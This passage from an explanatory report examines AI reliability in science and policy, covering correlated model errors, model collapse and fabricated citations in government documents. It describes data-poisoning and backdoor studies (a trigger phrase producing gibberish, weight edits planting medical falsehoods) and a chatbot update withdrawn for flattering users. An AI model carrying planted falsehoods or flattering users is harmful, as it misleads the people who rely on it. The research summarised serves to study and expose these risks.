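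The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. NewsGuard asked about specific falsehoods that the network was promoting, and some of its prompts assumed the falsehood was true. Few reliable sites write about a rumour that only the network has published. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the appearance of Kremlin-linked sites in chatbot answers to such gaps in reliable coverage, and they found little evidence that flooding the web had worked. If they are right, publishing accurate pages on neglected topics would help more than trying to match the network's volume.

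### How much false text it takes to change a model

Planting text in training data, known as data poisoning, has longer-lasting effects. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

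In this result, 250 documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase. It does not prove, as people sometimes claim, that 250 web pages can make any model believe anything. The gibberish was a new behavior with no competing evidence against it, whereas a false claim about a drug or an election usually has to compete with true ones. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on 40 false facts. The rate at which it accepted them rose from 0.08 with one document per fact to 0.28 with 100, but only to 0.32 with 500.

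A model can also retain a false story after losing its details. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, used Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists over the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. In fact, 183 people faced some form of legal action, and police had charged 24 over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose. The researchers trained copies of a model on the false posts, corrected versions or neutral text, then asked each copy for summaries, opinions and public briefings.

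The model copies trained on the false posts said people had been arrested for arson in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Most of the questions never mentioned arson. The claim was most common in public briefings, appearing in seven of nine, and the story often appeared without the inflated number. The samples are small, and results varied widely between training runs, from 2 answers in 12 to 8 in 12. The false posts also made up 1.76% of the training text, a far larger share than a planted story would likely have in a commercial model's training data.

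Tian and Rizoiu also tested how well direct questions detect poisoning. They taught eight models false capital cities, such as Berlin for France, and then had them play a guessing game that depended on knowing the right capital. On direct questions the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time, but in the game false choices rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Some models that still preferred the true capital on direct questions made more mistakes in the game. A developer who checks a model only with direct questions could therefore overestimate the damage or miss it.

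### Slant without a false source

An AI system's answer can be slanted even when every source behind it is genuine. Developers decide which texts a model learns from, which answers to reward in training, and what goes into the system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user's question). In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and began publishing its prompts.

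Someone with a copy of the model can also edit it directly. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers inserted false medical claims by changing 1.1% of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. They tested the method on 1,025 false statements. The edits did not noticeably reduce the model's performance on other medical tasks, so an ordinary quality test would not have exposed them. The danger is mainly with open models, which anyone can alter and share again.

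Governments also set limits on what AI systems say. Chinese rules in force since 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese chatbots commonly refuse or deflect questions about the Tiananmen Square killings. In the United States, an executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to buy only models that meet its standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". The order applies only to federal purchases, but it gives developers that want government contracts a reason to adjust their models' answers.

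*Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025) is the largest measurement of slant on policy questions. More than 10,000 Americans rated answers by 24 models to 30 political questions. The raters saw nearly all the models as leaning left, and on many questions Democrats as well as Republicans saw this slant. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, raters saw less slant. The study measures perception, which is what matters for public trust, but an answer can seem slanted because the evidence favours one side.

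Developers have responded with their own measurements. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. That figure covers all use of the product, most of which isn't political, so it doesn't contradict Westwood and colleagues. In November 2025, Anthropic published a test that gives a model matching requests from opposite political sides and compares the quality of the help. Its Claude models scored about 95% for even-handedness, slightly behind Gemini and Grok. Both companies designed and graded their own tests, and newer models have since replaced all the ones tested.

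Chatbots tend to agree with their users, so the slant of their answers differs from person to person. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it had made the chatbot too flattering, and said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback such as thumbs-up ratings. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) sets out a test on medical questions in which the user disputes a correct answer and sometimes cites an invented study. An adviser who already favours a policy could similarly push a chatbot into agreeing without meaning to, and then mistake its agreement for independent support.

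### Does training on AI-written text ruin later models?

If models learn from the web and AI now writes much of it, later models might become steadily worse. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) called this "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. A simple case shows how it happens. Suppose that a "model" is just a bell curve fitted to M numbers, and that each new generation fits its curve to M numbers drawn from the previous one. A sample tends to miss the rarest values, so the standard fit comes out slightly too narrow each time. After n generations the average variance, a measure of spread, is

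σ²ₙ = σ²₀ × (1 − 1/M)ⁿ

where σ²₀ is the original variance. With 100 numbers per generation, only about 37% of the variance is left after 100 generations. In a language model, the equivalent loss would fall first on rare facts, minority views and unusual phrasing.

Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly retrained a small language model on its own output, and it eventually produced nonsense. When they kept 10% of the original human text in each round, the decline was minor. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) compared replacing the old data with adding to it. In a simple statistical model, the error grew in proportion to the number of rounds if each round discarded the earlier data. If the data accumulated, the error never rose above about 1.64 times its starting level, however many rounds followed. Experiments with models of text, images and molecules showed the same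 pattern.

AI text on the web mostly adds to human text rather than replacing it, because old text mostly stays online and developers keep their earlier collections. Developers also train on AI-written text deliberately, particularly in mathematics and programming, where software can reject wrong answers before a model learns from them. Newer models have kept improving. Model collapse is therefore a danger mainly where AI text replaces human text and nobody filters it. However, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) calculate in a theoretical paper, *Strong Model Collapse*, that if even 1% of the training data is poor synthetic data, a model can stop improving as its training set grows.

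Separating AI text from human text is becoming impractical in science. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis estimating that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing. Many of those authors may have used AI only to correct their English, which does little harm to the findings. Accumulated data protects a model's average quality but doesn't ensure that any particular claim is true. A model can avoid collapse entirely and still learn about bixonimania from a journal article, especially if the article was retracted after the model's training data was collected.

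## What happens when many researchers and officials use the same models

If five people work out the same answer separately, their agreement is good evidence, because people working independently tend to make different mistakes. If all five read it in the same newspaper, their agreement is no better evidence than the newspaper report alone. Likewise, if a researcher asks five chatbots whether a drug works and they all agree, the strength of that evidence depends on how independent their answers are.

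In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that the probability that a group's majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows, provided that each member is right more than half the time and their mistakes are independent. The second condition fails when errors are correlated, meaning that different models or people make mistakes on the same questions.

### How many opinions five models are worth

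Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of independent opinions:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of opinions and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If n estimates each have error variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation r, their average has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. An average of m independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting the two variances equal gives m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

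With five models and a pairwise correlation of r = 0.6, the effective number of independent models is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5. Adding more models barely raises this number, because it can never exceed 1/r, which is about 1.7 here.

| Correlation r | 5 models | 9 models | Upper limit, however many models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
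| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The formula also applies to asking one model the same question repeatedly. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a paper on competition mathematics, calculates that eight attempts at r = 0.3 are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones. Giving each attempt a different problem-solving strategy did not remedy this.

### How often models make the same mistakes

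Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They used public results from Hugging Face, covering 349 models and 12,032 questions, and from Stanford's HELM, covering 71 models and 14,042 questions. The two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on HELM, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%, and 42% of the time on Hugging Face, where it would give 13%.

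More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. On HELM, agreement rose by about 5.5 percentage points for each standard deviation (a typical step away from the average) in one model's accuracy. Part of the reason may be that strong models get the easy questions right, so their remaining mistakes are on questions with a tempting wrong option or an error in the answer key. A better model still makes fewer mistakes, but checking it against another good model exposes a smaller share of them.

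These agreement rates can't serve as r in the formula because they leave out how often two models fail on the same question. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured r directly. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Over 1,000 items the average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent voters of the same accuracy who all agreed would almost never have been wrong. Across three such tests, human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes.

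An average correlation can also understate how often all the models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so no vote among them could have produced the right answer. That is 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models, though with only 17 cases the margin of error is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%.

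Voting can even do worse than using the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a user could not know which dissenter to believe. Models also share errors outside multiple choice. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough numerical estimates, and their errors correlated at about 0.65 once extreme cases had less weight, which makes the 15 estimates equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

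Policy often depends on forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors correlated at 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the human figure comes from other research and because forecasters who independently give a 70% chance to an event that never happens are all off by the same 0.7. Spiro found no sign that the models' errors had spread to people on the forecasting site Metaculus, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated.

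Mixing models helps somewhat. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) reports that combining three small models from different families made their errors more varied and their agreement more informative. But the system that combined them first learned from a few thousand questions with known answers, which a researcher with a new question doesn't have.

### Dependence on a few providers

Researchers have fewer companies to choose from than products. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) lists ChatGPT Deep Research, Gemini Deep Research and NotebookLM among its examples of research assistants, and Google makes the last two. Switching companies also adds little independence. In Chen's core group of 15 models, errors on a mixed set of questions correlated at 0.53 within a company and 0.46 between companies. On a harder set, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38.

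Different institutions can reject the same people or ideas without coordinating. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, whereas almost all would have got at least one if the rankings had been unrelated. Research funders who screened proposals with AI could likewise reject the same unusual projects, even if each funder picked its own model.

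Relying on a few companies also gives each of them a lot of control. When a company changes its model, every laboratory and ministry that uses the model may get the change at once, as ChatGPT's users did in April 2025 when an update made its answers more flattering. Colleagues who compared the model's answers might not notice anything wrong, because all the answers would have changed in the same way.

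### Producing more and understanding less

Messeri and Crockett (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* that AI output could narrow science even when it is correct. They describe four roles that scientists hope AI will fill. An "Oracle" would read the literature and suggest hypotheses, a "Surrogate" would replace human participants or other hard-to-get data, a "Quant" would analyse large datasets, and an "Arbiter" would judge papers.

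Messeri and Crockett argue that scientists trust AI tools because the tools seem objective and can do far more work than a person. The tools make some kinds of research easier, so scientists do more of them. Questions that don't suit the tools, such as those that depend on local detail or personal experience, then get less attention. Messeri and Crockett call the result a monoculture, after the practice of growing a single crop, which is efficient but leaves the whole crop vulnerable to one disease.

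They expect scientists to overlook the loss because of three illusions:

- **Explanatory depth.** A researcher whose model predicts an outcome with 97% accuracy believes she understands why it happens.
- **Exploratory breadth.** Scientists mistake the hypotheses that AI can test for all the hypotheses worth testing.
- **Objectivity.** Scientists believe that a tool has no point of view, or represents every point of view, when it reflects its developers and training data.

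The evidence for this is mostly indirect. People who search the internet for explanations overestimate what they know. Social scientists used more questionnaires and fewer measures of behaviour after they moved studies online. Neither finding shows that scientists who use AI understand less. Messeri and Crockett also argue that better models won't solve the problem, because it comes from how scientists use and trust them.

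One reply is that science has always depended on things nobody fully understands. *Of opaque oracles* makes this case against a related argument by the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen, using the example of AlphaFold2, a program that predicts protein shapes. The reply fits Hardwig's example of physicists who couldn't check most of their own paper. It works best where a laboratory can test the prediction, as it can with protein shapes, and it doesn't address the worry about which questions scientists stop asking.

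*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that AI can expand science's capacity to verify hypotheses as well as produce them. But it says this depends on redesigning institutions around verification and accountability, which concedes much of the less optimistic case. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) doubts that illusions are the main problem, because a university or journal can accept a polished AI text as a finding even if everyone involved knows that a model merely predicted the words. On this view, labeling AI output as a lead, and listing its counterexamples and the conditions for withdrawing it, would help more than warning scientists about their own overconfidence.

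*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) tests the monoculture argument in a simulation. Each research team has a strategy made up of many yes-or-no decisions, and the value of one decision can depend on others, as when a statistical method suits only one kind of patient data. Teams improve by changing a decision, copying a more successful neighbour or asking an AI. When the AI gave every team the same advice, it helped only if the decisions it advised on were largely independent of the rest and teams used it in moderation. Otherwise the teams settled too early on similar strategies and did worse in the long run. Advice fitted to each team's other decisions helped under a much wider range of conditions. This suggests that the design of the tools matters as much as how many scientists use them, though the simulation can't show how real laboratories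 behave.

### Does AI narrow the topics that scientists study?

The best-known evidence that AI use narrows science's focus is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), which *Nature* later accepted. Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to find the papers that applied AI among 41.3 million published in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI led their first project after 7.33 years on average, 1.37 years sooner than those who didn't.

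To measure breadth, the researchers mapped each paper to a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, then calculated how widely random batches of papers were spread. AI papers were spread 4.63% less widely than other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many people were working on the same popular problem without building on each other's results. AI work seemed to concentrate on topics with plentiful data.

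These numbers don't show that AI caused either the gains or the narrowing. Ambitious or well-funded scientists may adopt AI sooner. The gains remained when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers, but they acknowledge they can't fully identify the cause. The 4.63% is the difference between AI papers and other papers, so it doesn't mean science as a whole narrowed by that much. Only 0.75% of the papers used AI, and papers that share a method would probably lie closer together anyway.

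Most of those papers used older kinds of AI, such as programs that classify images. Findings from the period since ChatGPT differ. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched 2.1 million preprints for authors whose abstracts began to show signs of AI writing. These authors' output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN, relative to similar authors who showed no such signs. They also cited more books and slightly newer, less-cited work. That seems to conflict with the bias towards prominent authors in papers with fabricated references, but those papers are a small and probably unrepresentative group. Authors may turn to AI when they already have more to write up, so this study can't establish cause either.

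*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the content of 2.5 million papers overlapped from 2015 to 2025. The range of topics stayed steady in physics and mathematics. It narrowed in computer science, but the narrowing began long before ChatGPT. In the health and life sciences it seemed to narrow faster after 2022, but much of the narrowing disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases about things like licences and authors' roles.

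Scientists also seem to be moving between fields more. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine. In 2025, 35.5% of them published in a field that was new to them, up from 30.4% in 2022. Those whose papers showed the most AI writing were already exploring new fields more than others before 2023, but the gap widened afterwards. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) examined 69,209 health informatics papers and found that AI-assisted papers covered a narrower range of topics but cited more varied references.

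These results are compatible if AI methods draw researchers to subjects with plenty of data, while chatbots make it easier to read and write outside one's own field. So far there is little sign that chatbots have narrowed the range of topics studied across science as a whole. But scientists could study many different topics and still get their interpretations from the same model, and none of these measures would detect that.

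### One model at every stage of a policy

Governments normally have some protection against mistakes because different people handle different stages of a policy. Specialists summarise the evidence, the public and industry reply to a consultation, and critics look for objections. If the evidence summary contains a mistake, there is a fair chance that somebody at a later stage will recognise it. If an official gives all three jobs to one model, the same mistake can go unnoticed at every stage.

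Suppose a ministry is setting a limit for a chemical in drinking water, and its model wrongly treats a study of adults as if it covered infants. The model's evidence summary then reports no risk to infants. When the same model sorts 4,000 consultation replies, it files a toxicologist's letter about infants under "general concerns". When an official asks it for the best objections to the draft, it lists cost and enforcement but not the risk to infants. The minister receives three documents that agree, but if their errors correlate at 0.8, they provide only as much evidence as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent documents.

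Some officials may be tempted to test a draft on simulated citizens, a version of Messeri and Crockett's Surrogate. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports that when groups of models replayed people's discussions of a logic puzzle, they overstated how far the people had agreed. A ministry that relied on such a test could conclude that the public agreed when it was divided.

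A second company's model would catch some of the mistakes, but a person would probably catch more. People aren't fully independent of the models either, since the models learned from human writing. Spiro found that human forecasters' biases before ChatGPT already resembled those of the models, though the comparison covers only five subject areas. A reviewer who reads the AI summary first may also come to see the same points as important. The ministry would get a more independent opinion from someone who read a random sample of the original replies before seeing the summary.

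## How AI errors entered government documents

Since May 2025, readers have found references to non-existent works in official documents from the United States, Australia, Canada, South Africa and the European Union. Some of the organisations responsible have admitted using AI. In other cases, the only evidence of AI use is the references themselves. Readers discovered these errors because anyone can look up a reference, so the cases provide little evidence of how often other kinds of AI error enter government work.

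| Document | Errors reported | Wrong references | AI use | Who found the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US "Make America Healthy Again" report | May 2025 | At least 9 of 522 did not exist | Suspected | Journalists |
| Deloitte report for Australia | August 2025 | Several | Admitted | Academics |
| Deloitte report for Newfoundland and Labrador | November 2025 | Several | Admitted | Journalists |
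| EU cybersecurity agency's threat report | After publication in 2025 | 26 of 492 incorrect | Admitted | University researchers |
| South Africa's draft AI policy | April 2026 | At least 6 of 67 did not exist | Thought likely by the minister | A civil rights group and journalists |
| US teen pregnancy funding notices | July 2026 | 5 of 7 could not be found as cited | Suspected | Lawyers suing the government |

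### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

On 22 May 2025, a commission led by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on chronic illness in children. The commission produced the report's 78 pages and 522 references in little more than three months, according to KION, a California broadcaster. TribLive reported that Kennedy refused to give details about who wrote it, so outsiders can't tell who should have checked the references.

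A week later, *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don't Exist*, published by the non-profit news site NOTUS, identified seven references to studies that did not seem to exist. NOTUS contacted Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist whom the commission had credited with a paper on anxiety in adolescents. Keyes does study mental health, but she had not written that paper. The New York Times then found two more non-existent papers.

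The Washington Post found that dozens of the report's footnotes carried a tag typical of references copied from ChatGPT, as Tech Policy Press' *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* recounts. The tag is strong evidence that somebody used ChatGPT to find sources, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT wrote the report. The White House blamed "formatting issues" and the health department blamed "minor citation and formatting errors", but neither explains why the report cited a paper that its supposed author never wrote.

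The White House replaced all seven references within hours. NOTUS found that two of the replacements were real studies by the originally named authors, while the other five were completely different. Yet the health department said that the substance of the report had not changed. If a claim stays the same after its source is replaced with an unrelated one, the claim probably wasn't based on the original source.

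The BMJ's *White House scrambles to correct error strewn MAHA report* describes how officials at first marked their corrections, as scientific publishers do, but later made others without recording them. The corrections also introduced new errors. Several scientists whose work the commission had cited accurately said their research did not support its conclusions.

### Two reports by Deloitte

Governments often pay consultants to gather evidence. In August 2025 the Australian Financial Review reported suspicions about a study that the consulting firm Deloitte had written for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. Academics said the study contained fabricated references and quotations. According to iAfrica, Deloitte confirmed in a September email to the finance department that generative AI tools had produced errors in the footnotes and reference list. Deloitte issued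 a corrected version and later refunded part of its A$440,000 fee.

Deloitte's 526-page healthcare report for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador cost more than $1 million. In November 2025 The Independent, a local news outlet, revealed that it too contained false references. Deloitte said that it had used AI selectively, to support a small number of citations, and that it stood by its recommendations. It corrected the references and reissued the report. Canadian contract documents now require bidders to disclose how they intend to use AI.

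In both cases the errors got past Deloitte's own review and then past the client. The client was badly placed to catch them, because a department usually hires a consultant when it lacks the time or expertise to do the research itself. It relied on Deloitte much as Hardwig's layman relies on an expert, assuming that somebody at the firm had read the sources.

### The EU's cybersecurity agency and South Africa's AI policy

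ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, publishes reports on threats to European computer networks. Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German university, checked one of its 2025 reports and told Der Spiegel that 26 of the 492 footnotes, about 5%, were wrong. According to iAfrica, ENISA admitted that two of its reports contained sources invented by AI. Some of the 26 may be other kinds of error, since Tech Policy Press describes the faulty references as "AI-generated or otherwise erroneous". The agency later issued a revised version that corrected some of the links.

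AI law researcher Chiara Gallese blamed the technology less than ENISA's procedures, which she said lacked a compulsory verification step and a clear rule on AI use. Flawed procedures would matter more at ENISA than at most agencies because companies and governments may use its reports to decide which threats to prepare for.

South Africa's government published a draft national AI policy in April 2026. Article One, a civil rights group, said that at least six of the 67 sources in its bibliography were hallucinations, and the news site News24 reported that several of the journals did not exist. Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, withdrew the draft later that month. He said the "most plausible explanation" was that somebody had included AI-generated citations without verifying them, and promised consequences for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance. Because he was the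 minister in charge, his inference is stronger evidence than a critic's suspicion, but it is weaker than Deloitte's confirmation.

South Africa's government was the first to formally withdraw an official document because of AI hallucinations, iAfrica reports. Withdrawing a document takes more work than correcting its citations, but it also addresses doubts about the remaining sources. If nobody opened six of the sources, readers have reason to doubt whether anybody opened the other 61, and new footnotes wouldn't settle that. South Africa could start again fairly easily because the policy was still a draft.

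### The teen pregnancy ruling

In the United States, false references became part of a court case over funding for the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program, which Congress created in 2010 and gave $101 million for 2026. By law, three-quarters of the grant money must go to repeating programmes "proven effective through rigorous evaluation", and the rest to developing and testing new ones.

On 23 June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) invited grant applications under new conditions that required recipients to teach sexual abstinence and "body literacy", which HHS defined as understanding how the body works when healthy. Three days later it cancelled most of the existing grants (53 of 67, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Federal Judge Halts Proposed HHS Changes to Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program*, 2026). Two counties, a Planned Parenthood affiliate and a sex education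 organisation sued in July.

HHS had justified body literacy partly by stating that girls who learn it are "much more likely to remain abstinent compared to their body-illiterate peers". The plaintiffs disputed this claim in a legal memorandum (Public Citizen, 2026). One of their lawyers, Kate Talmor, had looked up the seven articles that HHS cited in the funding notices and could not find five of them as cited. Two seemed to be entirely made up. The other three were not in the journals that HHS named, but their titles were similar to those of articles in other journals. The plaintiffs argued that even if HHS had meant to cite those real articles, they did not support its claims.

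In his ruling on 19 August, Judge Christopher Cooper wrote that HHS had "(remarkably)" cited studies that appeared either not to exist or not to support its statements, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations" (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2026). Cooper did not rule that HHS had used AI, and the opinion doesn't identify who wrote the notices or what tools they used. HealthDay (2026) attributes the finding about the seven articles to Cooper, but he was quoting Talmor, who was working for one side. The government's lawyers said little to defend the policy itself, arguing that they could not discuss it fully at such short notice.

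**Why unsupported policy can be unlawful.** The Administrative Procedure Act lets American courts set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary and capricious". A decision fails this test if the agency

- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider,
- ignored an important aspect of the problem,
- gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence before it, or
- reached a result too implausible to put down to a difference of opinion or to expertise.

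A judge may not strike down a policy merely for being unwise. Cooper wrote that HHS was free to form its own view on teenage pregnancy, even on whether it is worth preventing. But the agency has to act reasonably and explain its reasons. When a reference turns out to be false, the agency loses part of that explanation.

Courts also judge an agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time, and reject reasons its lawyers think of later. So while the White House could simply replace seven references in an afternoon, HHS could not have defended its notices in court by finding better studies. It would have had to make the decision again, with real evidence.

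The false references were only one of many grounds for the ruling and take up a few sentences of the 61-page opinion. Cooper also found that HHS had left key terms undefined, offered no evidence for requiring abstinence teaching everywhere, and not explained why it was abandoning its earlier approach. HHS had acknowledged a "near absence" of national standards for teaching body literacy. The plaintiffs would probably have won at this stage even if all seven articles had been real.

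The court's *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) forbids HHS to carry out the new policy until a final ruling. Cooper found that the plaintiffs were likely to succeed, but warned that such conclusions are tentative because the court had not yet seen the full record. The order does not restore the cancelled grants, because Cooper was unsure whether his court or the Court of Federal Claims, which hears disputes over government contracts, had the power to do so.

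The order stopped the new policy but did not restart the old programmes. By late September HHS had spent about $500,000 of the $101 million, according to a letter from members of Congress described in NPR's *Congress passed $100 million for teen pregnancy prevention* (2026). Bridgercare, a non-profit that had taught sex education in 21 Montana counties, expected to lay off staff. On 30 September, the last day of the financial year, HHS awarded the consulting firm Guidehouse a contract for adolescent services worth up to $86.1 million. Hennepin County in Minnesota, one of the plaintiffs, has challenged the contract. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Diverting $86M in Teen Pregnancy Prevention Funds* says public records do not show whether the money came from the cancelled grants.

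Judicial review was a stronger check than any in the other cases because a judge can stop a policy, not just embarrass its authors as a journalist can. It was also fairly quick, with the order coming five weeks after the lawsuit. But a court can act only if someone harmed by a decision sues, and only if the decision is final and has legal consequences. The "Make America Healthy Again" report awarded no money and imposed no duties, so a court would probably have had nothing to review, however much the report influenced later policy.

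### Consultations, rules and briefings

Officials also use AI for work that has no footnotes. Errors there are harder to spot, because a reader would need the original documents to notice that something was missing or wrong.

The British government built a tool called Consult to sort replies to public consultations. A language model proposes a list of themes from the replies to each question, officials edit the list, and the model then assigns each reply to one or more themes. The first live test, in 2025, used more than 2,000 replies to a Scottish consultation on regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The government said the results were nearly identical to those of its officials.

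The published measure of agreement was an F1 score of about 0.76, on a scale where 1 means that the model and the officials assigned exactly the same themes. The formula is

F1 = 2A / (2A + B + C)

where A is the number of assignments that both made, B the number that only the model made, and C the number that only the officials made. Suppose the model and the officials each made 100 assignments. A score of 0.76 would mean that they agreed on 76, that the model added 24 which the officials rejected, and that it missed 24 which they considered correct.

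That may be good enough to rank the main themes, since many of the mistakes will cancel out. People sorting the same replies also disagree with one another, so a score of 1 isn't a realistic standard. But the score is an average that counts every assignment equally, so a tool could misfile one vital letter, like the toxicologist's in the drinking-water example, and score almost the same. Officials who check a model's choices instead of sorting the replies from scratch may also let doubtful ones stand, which would make agreement look higher than it is.

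The government expects large savings from Consult. It estimated that analysing its roughly 500 consultations a year takes 75,000 days and costs £20 million, and that the tool could take over much of that work. This projection is based on the cost of the present system, so it doesn't yet include the time officials will need to check the tool's output.

In July 2025 the Washington Post reported that US officials were using an AI tool to review about 200,000 federal regulations and identify those that no law required. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini write first drafts of new regulations. Drafting often takes months or years, so this could save a lot of time. But even a small mistake, such as a missing exception or a wrong threshold, would bind everyone subject to the rule.

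American agencies must normally publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before making it final. This gives engineers, companies and campaigners a chance to find such mistakes, but the protection weakens if the agency also relies on a model to read the comments. If the model misses a serious objection, the agency may have ignored "an important aspect of the problem", which is one ground for a court to strike down a rule.

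Politicians have started to consult chatbots directly. In March 2025 New Scientist used a freedom of information request to obtain the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, who had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said that he often used AI tools for a second opinion. Nobody has shown that a chatbot's mistake changed a decision in either case, but briefings are usually confidential, so outsiders could seldom discover such a mistake.

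The evidence that AI tools help is mixed here too. In a British trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, 20,000 civil servants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, mostly on tasks such as drafting and summarising. A separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that time savings had made staff more productive. Both trials used tools that are now out of date, and people's estimates of their own time savings are unreliable even with a good tool.

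### Where the checks failed

In all six cases with false references, outsiders announced the problem before the publishing body did. Journalists, academics, a campaign group and opposing lawyers found the errors, and most of them had a reason to look. The "Make America Healthy Again" report was politically contentious, and the teen pregnancy notices had cost the plaintiffs their grants. Outsiders have less reason to check an uncontroversial technical annex that threatens nobody's income, so errors there may never be found.

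Checking the citations would often have taken little work. The teen pregnancy notices cited seven articles, which one person could have looked up in an hour. South Africa's 67 sources might have taken a day or two. Lack of time may have contributed to the errors in the "Make America Healthy Again" report, but it can't explain why nobody checked seven citations before committing tens of millions of dollars. More likely, each person assumed somebody else had checked. Malatsi's statement mentions people responsible for quality assurance, so South Africa had at least nominally assigned the job.

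Officials also tended to treat their conclusions as if they did not depend on the references. They described the errors as formatting problems and replaced sources without revising the conclusions. Automated reference checks would prevent most of the embarrassment, but a department could pass such a check by citing real papers that nobody had read. A stricter procedure would make a named person responsible for each important claim and require that person to record which passage of the source supports it. Consultation summaries could follow the same rule, linking each theme to the replies behind it and listing the replies that fit no theme.

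## What it would take for trust to match reliability

An official who checks every sentence of an AI summary saves little time by using it, but officials who checked nothing have put invented studies into government documents. How much to check depends on how often the AI is right, how well the reader can spot its mistakes, and how much harm a mistake would do.

### Why matching the average isn't enough

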